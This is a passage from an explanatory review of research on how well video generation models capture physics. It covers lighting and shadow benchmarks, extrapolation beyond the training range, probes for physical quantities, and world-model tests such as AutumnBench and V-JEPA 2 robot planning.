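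A video model can predict a ball's path correctly but misplace its shadow, which can make the ball appear to rise off the ground. A tester who tracks only the ball would still give the video full marks.

### A grey sphere as a measuring instrument

*Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of lighting in generated pictures. The researchers had image generators add a light probe, a plain grey sphere, to a photograph of a real room, then compared its shading with that of a real sphere in the same place. A sphere works well because everyone knows its shape, and the half facing the camera includes every direction a visible surface can face.

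The photographs come from an existing collection of about 1,000 indoor scenes. The photographers placed a grey sphere and a chrome one in each scene and took 25 pictures, pointing a flash in a new direction each time. After removing overexposed, noisy and otherwise unsuitable pictures, Giroux and colleagues had 23,023 images with 24 lighting directions.

They find the true direction of the light from the highlight on the real grey sphere, which is slightly glossy. If the highlight lies halfway from the centre of the sphere's image to its edge, the surface there is tilted 30 degrees, so by the mirror rule the light comes from 60 degrees away from the camera's direction.

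Before a model is given the photograph, a program covers both spheres with flat grey discs so the model can't copy their shading. The model is instructed to draw two matte grey spheres over the discs, shaded to match the existing light. Another program finds the new spheres and discards those that are badly shaped, cut off or not properly shaded. A matte sphere has no highlight to measure, so the program renders another sphere and adjusts the light, the material and the room's general illumination until the two look as similar as possible. The model's error is the angle between the resulting light direction and the true one.

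Giroux and colleagues tested 16 models, which they describe as spanning four years of releases. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Released | Size in billions of parameters | Median error in light direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill [dev] | November 2024 | 11.9 | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6.2 | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 9.1 | 15.7° |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32.2 | 15.8° |
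| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 3.9 | 16.7° |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 17.1 | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17.4 | 28.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8.1 | 34.8° |

Across all 16 models, accuracy didn't improve with release date or number of parameters. The best and worst models came out within about a month of each other, and FLUX.2 [dev] was no more accurate than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, despite being more than three times as large. Google's Nano Banana models were the most accurate of those available only as a commercial service, but slightly less accurate than the two best open models. Giroux and colleagues infer that developers don't train for accurate lighting, and that models acquire it as a by-product of learning to make attractive pictures. The results fit that explanation, although nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they reward in training.

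The team tried four wordings of the instruction on four of the models, from "two grey spheres" to a full description of the task, and found no significant change in the accuracy of the light direction. Wording affected Veo 3's results on symmetry puzzles far more. Asking for a lighter or darker sphere had little effect on its brightness, so the team couldn't separate the strength of the light from the paint and measured only direction and colour. Colour errors were fairly small, with every model's median below the level at which people see two clearly different colours.

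### Lamps to the side and behind

Errors depended strongly on where the light came from. The next table leaves out the three least accurate models.

| Direction of the light | Average of the models' median errors |
|---|---|
| Front (the camera's side of the sphere) | 11.5° |
| Above | 11.9° |
| Right | 20.0° |
| Left | 22.7° |
| Above right | 22.7° |
| Above left | 22.9° |
| Above and behind the sphere | 41.9° |

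Models tend to draw the light closer to the front than it really is. When they draw it 30 degrees to one side, the real light is about 54 degrees to that side, based on a line fitted to the results. In several models, including Nano Banana 2, the drawn angle hardly increases once the real light is more than about 30 degrees from the front. The two most accurate models have a milder form of the same tendency.

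The models use the photograph to estimate the direction of the light, but their estimates are biased towards the front. If they lit every sphere from the front, their error would be the full angle of the lamp, which for a lamp at the side would be much more than 20 to 23 degrees. The bias could come from the training pictures, since photographers often work with the light behind them.

Some of the 42 degrees for light from above and behind may come from the difficulty of measuring the light's direction. If the light is 120 degrees away from the direction of the camera, only a quarter of the sphere's visible disc is lit, and the program has to infer the direction from a crescent. The program's median error was 2.6 degrees on artificial spheres lit from known directions. On the real grey spheres, its results differed from those of the highlight method by 9.4 degrees, which Giroux and colleagues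 treat as an upper limit on their measurement error. They don't give separate figures for light from behind.

FLUX.1 Fill's measured error was 11.4 degrees, but this includes the measuring method's own error of 9.4 degrees. If the two sources of error are independent and add up like ordinary random errors, the model's own error is only about 6.5 degrees. The best models may therefore be more accurate than their scores, and the half-degree difference between the top two is not meaningful. The same correction would barely change Stable Diffusion 3.5's result. A separate comparison of how brightness is spread over the generated and real spheres, which doesn't require estimating a light direction, produced a similar ranking.

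Discarding bad spheres could distort the results as well, since each model is judged only on its usable spheres. In a trial on part of the collection, Z-Image Turbo produced a usable sphere 99 per cent of the time and Qwen Edit only 34 per cent. Qwen Edit's failures were often spheres placed elsewhere in the room or partly outside the frame, yet it came sixth for light direction. Failing to follow an instruction and misjudging the light are separate faults here, although some models, such as Hunyuan 2.1, had both.

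### Two places in one room

These pictures are all still, so they test the light in a scene but not how it changes as an object moves. One part of *Shedding Light* comes closer to testing that change. The direction of a nearby light should differ from one place to another. Because each model fills in two spheres, Giroux and colleagues could check whether the light direction differs between them as it does in the real room.

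For 12 of the 16 models, the median discrepancy between the generated and the real difference was 5 degrees or less. Giroux and colleagues conclude that most models infer the lighting of the whole room instead of just blending each sphere with its surroundings. But the real differences can't have been very large, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 was only 7.3 degrees off even though, according to the team, its spheres largely lack this variation. A discrepancy of 5 degrees is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the effect. Z-Image Turbo's discrepancy was close to zero, which is better evidence. The measure also compares only the size of the change, so two spheres could both be lit from the wrong side and still get a perfect result.

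The model generates both spheres in each pair at once, in a single picture. In a video, it would have to keep track of the lamp's position while the ball moved, and perhaps after the lamp had left the frame.

### Recovering light from video models

*Video Generation Models Are Inherent Lighting Estimators* (Cai, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to video. Film crews often photograph a chrome ball on set because its reflections record the light from nearly all directions. V-LITE, the team's system, uses a small version of the video model Wan 2.1 to paint such a ball into the middle of an existing video, then unwraps the reflection into a panoramic map of the light. The team trained the model further on 8,000 panoramic videos and 800 still panoramas, and changed the part that encodes pictures to handle the large difference in brightness between a lamp and a wall.

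Much of the light comes from outside the frame, so the model has to estimate what is there from its effects on the visible scene. The table shows how far the main light in each map was from its true direction.

| System | Error in light direction |
|---|---|
| DiffusionLight-Turbo, frame by frame | 37.7° |
| V-LITE | 41.6° |
| StyleLight, frame by frame | 44.2° |
| Wan 2.1 editing model without V-LITE's additions | 44.7° |

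The extra training and the new encoder improved the estimated light direction by only three degrees. This supports the claim in the title, since the video model must have had most of this ability already, although it had some help: Cai and colleagues used the true maps to restore the range of brightness that the model can't produce. But the ability is modest. If the true directions were spread evenly over the upper half of the surroundings, a system that always answered "straight above" would have a median error of 60 degrees, and it would do better in rooms with ceiling lamps. Without a score for that fixed answer on the same material, it is hard to say how much of the result comes from information in the scene.

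DiffusionLight-Turbo, which is based on an image generator and treats each frame separately, estimated the direction of the light more accurately than V-LITE. V-LITE gave steadier results from frame to frame and was faster, taking 80 seconds for a video instead of about 12 minutes. These results therefore provide no evidence that training on video teaches a model more about where light comes from.

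The 42 degrees here can't be compared with the 11 to 35 degrees in *Shedding Light*, because the scenes differ and a mirror ball has to show the room behind the camera, while a matte sphere needs only the right gradient from light to dark.

### Shadows in generated images and videos

Shadows are a larger feature to check than shading. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2024) tested shadows and perspective in still images in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*. They trained programs to separate generated from real images using only geometric information, such as the directions of straight lines or the relation between objects and their shadows. Even without access to the pixels, the programs could identify generated images, including ones that simpler detectors had misclassified. This shows that shadows in the generated images differed systematically from real ones, but not how large the errors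 were, and the generators are now more than two years old.

*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings to evaluate generated videos. Eight models each generated 250 videos from a first frame and a text that states the expected outcome. The team recruited 459 annotators through universities to rate the videos from 1 to 5, and kept the ratings of 352 after removing careless annotators, such as those who gave everything the same score. The benchmark covers 13 physical laws, of which six apply to solid objects, five to fluids and two to optics. Each annotator rated a video only on the two to four laws that applied to it.

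The optical laws concern reflections and cast shadows, and none of the 13 laws covers shading on an object. For shadows, annotators judged whether the direction, placement and movement were plausible given the lights and objects. There were only 30 scenes for shadows and 17 for reflections, so Lin and colleagues publish a combined optical score, which ranged from 2.78 for LTX-2 to 3.69 for Veo 3.1. Averaged over the eight models, optics scored 3.24, fluids 3.08 and solid objects 2.79, and every model did better on optics than on solid objects. Cosmos 2B ranked seventh overall but scored above average on optics, at 3.35.

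These scores could mean that models handle light better than collisions, that viewers notice a ball passing through a wall but overlook a shadow that points the wrong way, or that the optical scenes were easier. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Annotators also seem to have sometimes let the rest of a video affect their shadow scores. They gave a video of a frisbee flying across a lawn 1.0 for its shadow, but they also gave it between 1.0 and 1.5 on every other question, so its other flaws may have lowered the shadow's score.

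Vision-language models are not a reliable check on human ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the frisbee's shadow full marks. For a Veo 3.1 video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, the annotators rated the shadow 4.3, but Gemini rated it 1 because it was "baked into the object" and turned with it. If Gemini was right, the annotators missed an error that a test of shading should find. Lin and colleagues present this as a mistake by Gemini, but ratings from untrained annotators can't settle who was right. Gemini's average for the optical laws also rose from 2.64 to 3.28 when the team gave it specific questions to check, such as whether a shadow stays in place while its object moves. Their own judge, PhyJudge-9B, comes much closer to the human averages, but it was trained on human ratings, so it would probably miss the same errors people do.

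### The missing test of shading on a moving object

In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure shadows with programs rather than human judgments. They test interactive video models, which respond to a user's controls, on nine scenes built in the game engine Unity. In one scene, a camera moves through a sunlit setting while programs outline the shadows in every frame. The measures include whether the shadows of different objects imply the same position of the sun, whether that position jitters from frame to frame, and whether each shadow keeps a stable area and shape. Only the comparison between objects would detect a shadow that steadily points in the wrong direction. The team reports that models often produce good-looking video that responds properly to the controls but has incoherent lighting.

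Other measures of lighting give higher scores to videos whose lighting stays the same. *MBench* (2026) scores "lighting consistency" by how stable a video's overall brightness and colour are, for instance when the camera leaves a place and comes back. A video in which a ball kept the same shading as it rolled away from a lamp would lose almost no points. *Lighting in Motion* (2025), which introduces a method for estimating light from video, points out that a common measure of consistency is misleading because some change is correct. Its tests include clips with a moving object, a moving camera or changing light, and it criticises an earlier method for not varying the light enough as a sphere moves deeper into a scene. But these tests assess programs that estimate the light in existing videos, not videos that a model predicts.

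There seems to be no published test that measures the shading on a moving object frame by frame and compares it with the shading the object's path should produce, but one could be built from existing tools. A simulator could supply the first frames of a video in which a matte ball rolls away from beneath a lamp. A tracker could then find the ball in each frame the model generates, and the fitting program from *Shedding Light* could estimate the direction of the light on it. With the lamp 2 m above the starting point, as in the earlier example, that direction should turn by 27 degrees after the ball has rolled 1 m and by 45 degrees after 2 m. A model that only copied the shading from the opening frames would start with no error, but it would be 10 degrees off after 35 cm, which is about the fitting program's error on real spheres, and 45 degrees off after 2 m.

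Such a test would need to check its own measurements by running the program on a correctly rendered clip of the same path. Giroux and colleagues found larger errors for spheres that take up more of the picture, so the measured error might grow as a ball approaches even if its shading were perfect. The tester would also have to keep the ball matte and the lamp still. The test would need a version in sunlight too, where the shading should hardly change, because otherwise a model could do well by rotating the shading on anything that moves.

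### Errors that people do not see

People are poor judges of the direction of light. Giroux and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Lopez-Moreno and colleagues in which observers had to pick out the object lit differently from the others. They began to do better than guessing only when the light was off by about 30 degrees for rendered abstract shapes, and by between 30 and 40 degrees for real images. A 2015 study by Tan and colleagues suggests a limit of 40 degrees for complicated outdoor scenes. Both studies used few scenes and changed the light in coarse steps, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

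Fifteen of the 16 models in *Shedding Light* have a median error below 30 degrees, so most viewers would probably accept most of their spheres. V-LITE's average error on the benchmark was about 42 degrees, but when Cai and colleagues used its maps to light virtual objects in 20 videos, ten participants called the lighting "perfect" in two-thirds of their answers and a failure in less than 2 per cent. The videos weren't the same in both tests, so the light may have been more accurate in the ones people saw, but their approval doesn't prove that it was.

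Human ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether a video's lighting is correct. They can reveal a missing shadow, or one that stays behind when its object moves, but a video could get a high optical score in PhyGround even if the lighting direction were wrong by 20 or 30 degrees in every frame. If the thresholds for still images also hold for a moving ball, the ball in the proposed test could roll more than a metre with its shading unchanged before viewers began to notice. Motion might make the error easier to see or distract viewers from it, and the cited studies don't establish which.

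This insensitivity also makes it unclear whether understanding the physical world requires accurate shading. Someone can catch a ball, avoid a chair and know that a lamp casts shadows without noticing that the shading on a vase is 30 degrees off. If people understand the physical world and still miss such errors, a model shouldn't fail a test of understanding just because it makes them. The shadow experiments suggest that people use light mainly to get the information they need, which is often where objects are.

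The comparison somewhat undervalues the test, though. People don't have to produce every pixel, whereas a video model learns by reproducing the shading in its training videos. If it still gets the shading wrong, it has failed to learn a regularity in those videos. Accuracy also matters for practical reasons. Giroux and colleagues mention videos made to train self-driving cars, where a shadow that looks convincing to people but is incorrect could teach the car something false.

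How the shading changes is better evidence of understanding than how accurate it is in any one frame. A model might place the lamp 25 degrees too close to the front and still turn the shading by the right amount as the ball rolls, move the shadow to match, and keep the ball's path the same when someone moves the lamp. It would still be predicting the lamp's effects correctly, despite the error in position. Another model might start with perfect shading, because the opening frames supplied it, and then carry it along unchanged as if it were painted on the ball, an error that a viewer might not notice for the first metre.

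## Whether models learn laws, and whether watching is enough

Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't tell whether it has learned a physical law or memorized similar footage. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own models on videos they made, then testing the models on motion they left out of those videos.

### Inside and outside the training range

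Kang, Yue and colleagues did this on a large scale in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They simulated two-dimensional scenes with three kinds of motion: a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball launched horizontally and falling. For each kind, they made sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos and trained diffusion models with 22 million to 310 million parameters from scratch. Only the network that compresses the frames was pretrained, and they checked that it preserved the motion. Each model received three frames, enough to show how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip.

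For a ball moving at constant speed within the training range, the 310-million-parameter model's average speed error was 0.012, close to the measuring program's error of 0.010 on the true videos. For balls outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Training speeds in the team's related experiments ranged from 1 to 4. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, a medium-sized model's error there fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

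The models missed a very simple rule. The crude predictor from the first section, which extends the trend in the pixels, would correctly predict constant sideways motion at any speed.

The models were more accurate for values missing from within the training range than for values outside it. In one experiment, the training videos contained only slow balls (1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed between these ranges, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards a training speed. When the team narrowed the gap, the model predicted the speeds within it correctly. Predictions of collisions were also good for combinations of speeds among the training examples and poor for those outside them.

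### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues argue that the models imitate the most similar training video when given something new. In one test, they trained two models on fast balls and then tested them on slow ones. One model's training videos showed balls moving only to the right. The other's also included mirrored videos, with balls moving to the left, and that model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction mid-clip, although nothing in the scene could turn it round.

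They also tested which features a model uses to find a similar training case. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model received opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, it turned the blue ball into a square or the red square into a ball. When colour competed with size, the ball kept its colour and changed size in all 202 tests. Colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape. This kind of copying could explain some of the size errors in finished models, because a ball that grows to match a training ball of the same colour would break the scale-depth invariant.

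Every blue object in the training videos was a square, so nothing in them showed these models that colour and shape are independent. But the opening frames showed a ball, and a model that had learned that objects keep their shape would have kept it a ball.

Results were more encouraging for new combinations of familiar objects. The team used a simulator in which a red ball and four other types of object fall and collide. The four types were chosen from eight, which gives 70 combinations, and the team kept ten of these for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

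| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of training videos matters more than the number. Each added combination also brought 100,000 more videos, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects, but variety is the more likely cause of the improvement. When trained on only six combinations, the model already handled those six well, so it had enough videos of each. Model size also helped, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24 per cent of the new ones wrong.

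In *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical laws, finished models generally did worse when laws were combined so that the result of one became the starting point for another, as when the speed of a falling ball determines what happens in a collision. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

### What earlier training adds

The models in these experiments had seen only simple moving shapes. A model already trained on ordinary video might need only a few examples to learn a law. Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PISA Experiments* by fine-tuning Open-Sora, a general video model, which means they continued its training on a small set of 5,000 simulated clips of falling objects. For testing, they filmed 361 real drops, with a thin wire holding each object still until its release.

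Before fine-tuning, Open-Sora and the seven other models tested often left the object hanging in the air or even moved it upwards. Fine-tuning cut Open-Sora's average error in the object's position on the real clips from 0.175 to 0.076, while the best of the other models had an error of 0.138. Further training that rewarded correct motion or depth reduced Open-Sora's error to 0.067. Starting the main network from random weights gave clearly worse results, so the earlier training on ordinary video had helped. Jain and Wu's fine-tuning of Wan 2.2 on RigidBench, also with 5,000 clips, is consistent with these results.

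The improvement weakened outside the training range. The training objects were 1 to 3 m from the camera, and the test added distances of up to 5 m and heights of up to 2.5 m. The average error in landing time roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. Longer falls explain little of this, since a 2.5 m fall takes 0.71 seconds and a 1.5 m fall takes 0.55 seconds. The average IoU dropped from 0.155 to 0.049, although distant objects appear smaller, which makes overlap harder.

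The PISA study also tested how the model handles an image that is consistent with more than one outcome. Suppose a camera is 0.5 m above the floor and the underside of an object appears 500 pixels above the horizon, with a focal length of 1000 pixels. If the object is 1 m away, it is 1 m above the floor and lands after 0.45 seconds. If it is 3 m away, it is 2 m above the floor and lands after 0.64 seconds. Given only this picture, a model should generate both outcomes, and those in between, in the right proportions.

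The team trained a version of the model on ambiguous scenes like this and generated 128 videos from each of 50 images. The individual falls were consistent with a real object at some distance falling under normal gravity, which is good evidence that the model had learned how gravity and perspective work together, at least within this kind of scene. But the distribution of landing times was wrong for all 50 images. With 128 videos per image, the statistical test can detect a gap as small as roughly 13 percentage points between the cumulative distributions, so the errors need not have been large.

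### A reply from swinging lamps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, provide the strongest evidence so far that video models do more than copy the most similar training example. They adapted six pretrained models, including Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5, to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They trained the models on 5,206 simulated clips. The only training goal was to reproduce the video, and it included no pendulum equation.

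A pendulum's period T, the time for one full swing, is almost the same for all small swings but grows for wide ones:

T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

T₀ is the period of a very small swing, and θ is the widest angle in radians. The period lengthens by about 7 per cent as the widest angle increases from 10 to 60 degrees. This effect was barely visible in training, because only 1 per cent of the two-second windows contained swings beyond 45 degrees.

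The team then released lamps at different angles with no earthquake. After seeing two seconds of the swing, five of the six models reproduced the longer period of wider swings. They were not simply continuing the rhythm they had seen, because when the team substituted a false swing whose period didn't depend on its width, the effect shrank only a little and recovered within six seconds.

Given a single picture, only Wan reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. HunyuanVideo's lamp stayed still at 60 degrees, although the model made it swing properly when given video of it moving. HunyuanVideo had failed to predict that a motionless lamp at an angle would fall, but a tester who used only single pictures would have concluded that it could not model pendulums at all.

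Wan also extrapolated. The rods and lamps in training had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 m, and the tests included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m. The swing of Wan's lamps implied lengths within about 6 per cent of the true ones, whereas copying the nearest training case would have produced errors of 14 to 17 per cent.

The team also trained two networks on the same clips without pretraining. Their error on ordinary test clips was about half Wan's. But they extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, whereas Wan did so in all 36, and they merged the objects in three-object scenes into one. So a model can fit its training clips more closely and still generalise worse. The lack of pretraining may also explain why the models of Kang and colleagues failed outside their training range, since they too were trained from scratch.

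However, using a pretrained model means losing some of the control that made the earlier experiments informative. The adaptation clips don't include a 1.76 m lamp, but Wan's original training videos may have included pendulums of many lengths. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can do more than copy the clips used to adapt it, but not whether it would extrapolate beyond all of its training data.

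Brief events remained difficult. A block rocking on the floor should lose speed each time it hits the ground, but in the generated videos it lost only about 31 per cent as much as it should have. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the lengthening of the period affects every swing, while an impact is over in an instant. All the adaptation clips used a fixed side view without perspective, so these results don't test predictions of apparent size.

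### Looking for physical quantities inside a model

Another way to look for learned physics is to estimate quantities such as gravity from a model's internal activity. In *The Power of Next-Frame Prediction for Learning Physical Laws* (2024), Winterbottom, Hudson and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next frame in six simulated worlds, including a pendulum, a roller coaster, colliding blocks and an asteroid orbiting a moon. They then froze each network and trained a single linear layer on its activity to estimate a hidden quantity, such as the mass of the moon or the strength of gravity from five frames.

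The errors in these estimates were 1.28 to 6.24 times smaller than those from networks with random weights, so learning to predict frames had made physical quantities easier to recover. This is compatible with the evidence of copying, because a model also needs some internal measure of acceleration to find a past video with the same gravity. The tests used the same ranges as the training, so they can't distinguish a law from a well-organised memory of past videos. In one roller-coaster video, the ball sped off the top of the screen, perhaps because the network had learned that a ball above a rail at that angle usually goes up.

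In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) applied similar readouts to three large pretrained models, using the falling-ball videos from *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three (R² of at least 0.99). They recovered its starting speed almost as well from CogVideoX and LTX, but less well from a small version of Wan (R² of 0.88). Jain and Wu also found velocity hard to read from Wan.

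A readout could also classify videos as possible or impossible, with an average accuracy over two tests of 81 per cent for Wan and 71 per cent for V-JEPA 2. The compressed frames that go into the diffusion models gave only 50 per cent, so the networks must have computed the useful information. The readout's scores for both models are much higher than the near-chance preferences in LikePhys, but it was trained on labelled examples of impossible videos and could have used any visible difference between the two kinds. Esmati and colleagues call their evidence correlational, and when they disrupted different layers, the layers that most affected plausibility were not the easiest to read.

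In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimated three properties that a still picture doesn't reveal: how bouncy a ball is, how thick a liquid is, and how much friction slows a sliding object. They trained readouts from two frozen models, V-JEPA 2 and the video generator DynamiCrafter, on 10,000 simulated videos for each property. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true values, along with the results of a program that measures the motion directly.

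| Property | System | Simulation, same conditions as training | Simulation, new viewpoints and lighting | Real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Viscosity | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
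| Friction | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Viscosity estimates carried over to real video almost as well as direct measurement did. Friction estimates did not, but training the readout further on real clips with other objects and surfaces raised the correlations to 0.82 for DynamiCrafter and 0.71 for V-JEPA 2. The frozen models must already have represented something useful about friction, and the original readout had relied on cues that real videos lack, such as a grid on the floor. The readout is itself a trained network, so comparing these results with those from an untrained video model would help estimate how much the readout learned by itself.

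A model that represents friction doesn't necessarily generate it correctly. In WorldBench, generated wooden surfaces had about twice the friction of real ones. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that errors may often arise when a model uses the information to produce a video.

### Training on what children see

Babies learn within months to expect objects to persist. If their advantage over models comes from the kind of scenes they see, training a model on such scenes should help. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They tested it on IntPhys 2, the harder set of matched possible and impossible videos.

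| Model | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | The same collection | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

All four perform far below people. Neither using video filmed from children's point of view nor using about 3,700 times as much video made a clear difference, and Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. They suggest adding a record of the child's own movements, since children may learn physics by comparing what they do with what they then see.

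The experiment doesn't test that suggestion, because no model in it received any data about actions. Training sets are also hard to compare when every model scores close to chance. Short memory may also have limited all the models. The 472 hours is only about six weeks of a toddler's waking life, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection might do better.

Watching video does help models on easier tests, as V-JEPA's results on the original IntPhys show. More varied videos also helped with new combinations of objects, and general pretraining helped with falling objects and swinging lamps. It is not yet known whether there are things that models cannot learn from video, however much they watch.

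### What an intervention adds

If every red ball in a collection of videos is rubber and every blue one is steel, a model that uses colour to predict bouncing will be right every time, and more videos of the same kind will never correct it. An experimenter can test in one trial whether colour or material matters by painting a steel ball red and dropping it, because choosing the colour breaks its usual link with the material. A model that only watches videos depends on someone having already done this on camera.

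Ordinary video contains many interventions, such as people kicking, dropping and stacking things. A model that sees both the kick and the ball's motion can learn a good deal about kicking. But it can't choose what to try next, and it seldom has a record of the forces involved. Some properties also stay hidden until someone acts. For example, a full carton and an empty one can look identical until somebody lifts them.

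A tester can also intervene on a model trained only by observation. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video might fall because the model understands the scene or only because the prompt mentions falling. Changing the scene but not the prompt helps separate these explanations.

Li, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with their lamps. Halfway through a 12-second clip, they halved the shaking, switched it to something else or stopped it, leaving everything before that point unchanged. Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases, although no earthquake in its training clips had changed in this way. Of the other five models, four followed it in between 53 and 63 cases, and one in 27. In another test, they gave Wan a false lamp length that should have changed the period by 17 per cent. The period corresponding to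 the generated swing changed by only about 0.3 per cent, because the model relied on the length shown in the picture.

A model can therefore answer some what-if questions without having acted. But these models' training clips came with a precise record of how the ceiling moved, which ordinary viewers don't have. The result is better evidence for adding information about causes to video than for relying on video alone.

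### Exploring a world before answering questions

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a test in which the learner has to gather its own evidence. Researchers at the Basis Research Institute led the project, with co-authors at MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. AutumnBench contains 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid, each with its own rules. Some resemble simple video games, while others imitate processes such as plant growth.

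The player first explores a world without a goal, by clicking squares, pressing arrow keys, waiting or resetting everything to the start. The player then faces one of three tasks:

- choosing, from six options, what belongs in the hidden part of a final frame
- noticing when one of the world's rules changes
- finding a series of actions that produces a given arrangement

The team tested 517 people and five language models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. People did better than the models on all three tasks and in every world. Waiting and resetting each made up about an eighth of people's actions, while every model used less than 7 per cent of its actions for both together. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat many of their previous actions, as a scientist repeats an experiment. The models often kept to the rules they had inferred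 even when the test phase contradicted those rules.

The gap between people and models on AutumnBench depends partly on the scoring. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, while each model had a single attempt. If half the people solved a problem, the human score would be perfect, but a model with the same ability would fail half the time. The models also received the grids as lists of colour words instead of pictures. The models are more than a year old, so the results don't show what the best current models can do, and AutumnBench doesn't test video models.

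It also doesn't show that acting is necessary for learning. To test that, the team would need a group that only watched recordings of other people's exploration before taking the same test. Comparing the two groups would show whether choosing the experiments matters in itself or whether seeing informative ones is enough. Warrier and colleagues likewise say they haven't established whether resetting causes better performance.

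### Planning with a robot, and whether it needs pixels

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues used mostly video, plus a small amount of data on actions. They first trained Meta's V-JEPA 2 model on internet video, without any information about actions. They then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the arm's movements. The second network predicts how V-JEPA 2's representation of the scene will change after a given movement.

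The system plans from a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of many possible movements, carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, then observes the scene again and repeats the process. On robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, it picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. Most of its training came from video, but it also needed some robot data to learn what its commands would do.

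The result is weaker evidence of intuitive physics, because the arm moved slowly, nothing had to roll or fly, and the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate goals. V-JEPA 2 scores close to chance on IntPhys 2, so a model can plan these robot movements without reliably recognising impossible events.

LeCun prefers this approach to generating pixels. Assran and colleagues compared the two by adapting Cosmos to the same robot data. Cosmos considered fewer options but took about four minutes to plan each movement, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and it succeeded less often. Such slow planning is a serious disadvantage for a machine that has to react to its surroundings.

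But part of the difference may come from how Cosmos generates video rather than from the pixels themselves. CausVid made a diffusion model many times faster by converting it to work sequentially. For the swinging lamps, Li, Wang and colleagues found that one to three noise-removal steps gave more accurate motion than four to 40, since there was only one right answer. Training on pixels also doesn't seem to prevent a model from representing physics. DynamiCrafter came close to V-JEPA 2 on several of the properties that Zhan and colleagues measured, and the diffusion models that Esmati and colleagues tested separated possible from impossible videos better than V-JEPA 2 did.

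Good-looking frames are still a poor guide to whether a plan will work, as CogVideoX's results in RoboPhys-3D showed. Sometimes the frames also lack the detail that determines the outcome. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a ball approaches a gap almost exactly as wide as itself, and a difference of less than a pixel determines whether it gets through. The model generated a plausible video with the wrong outcome. Better prediction from the same frames would not solve this, but a robot could find out by gently pushing the ball.
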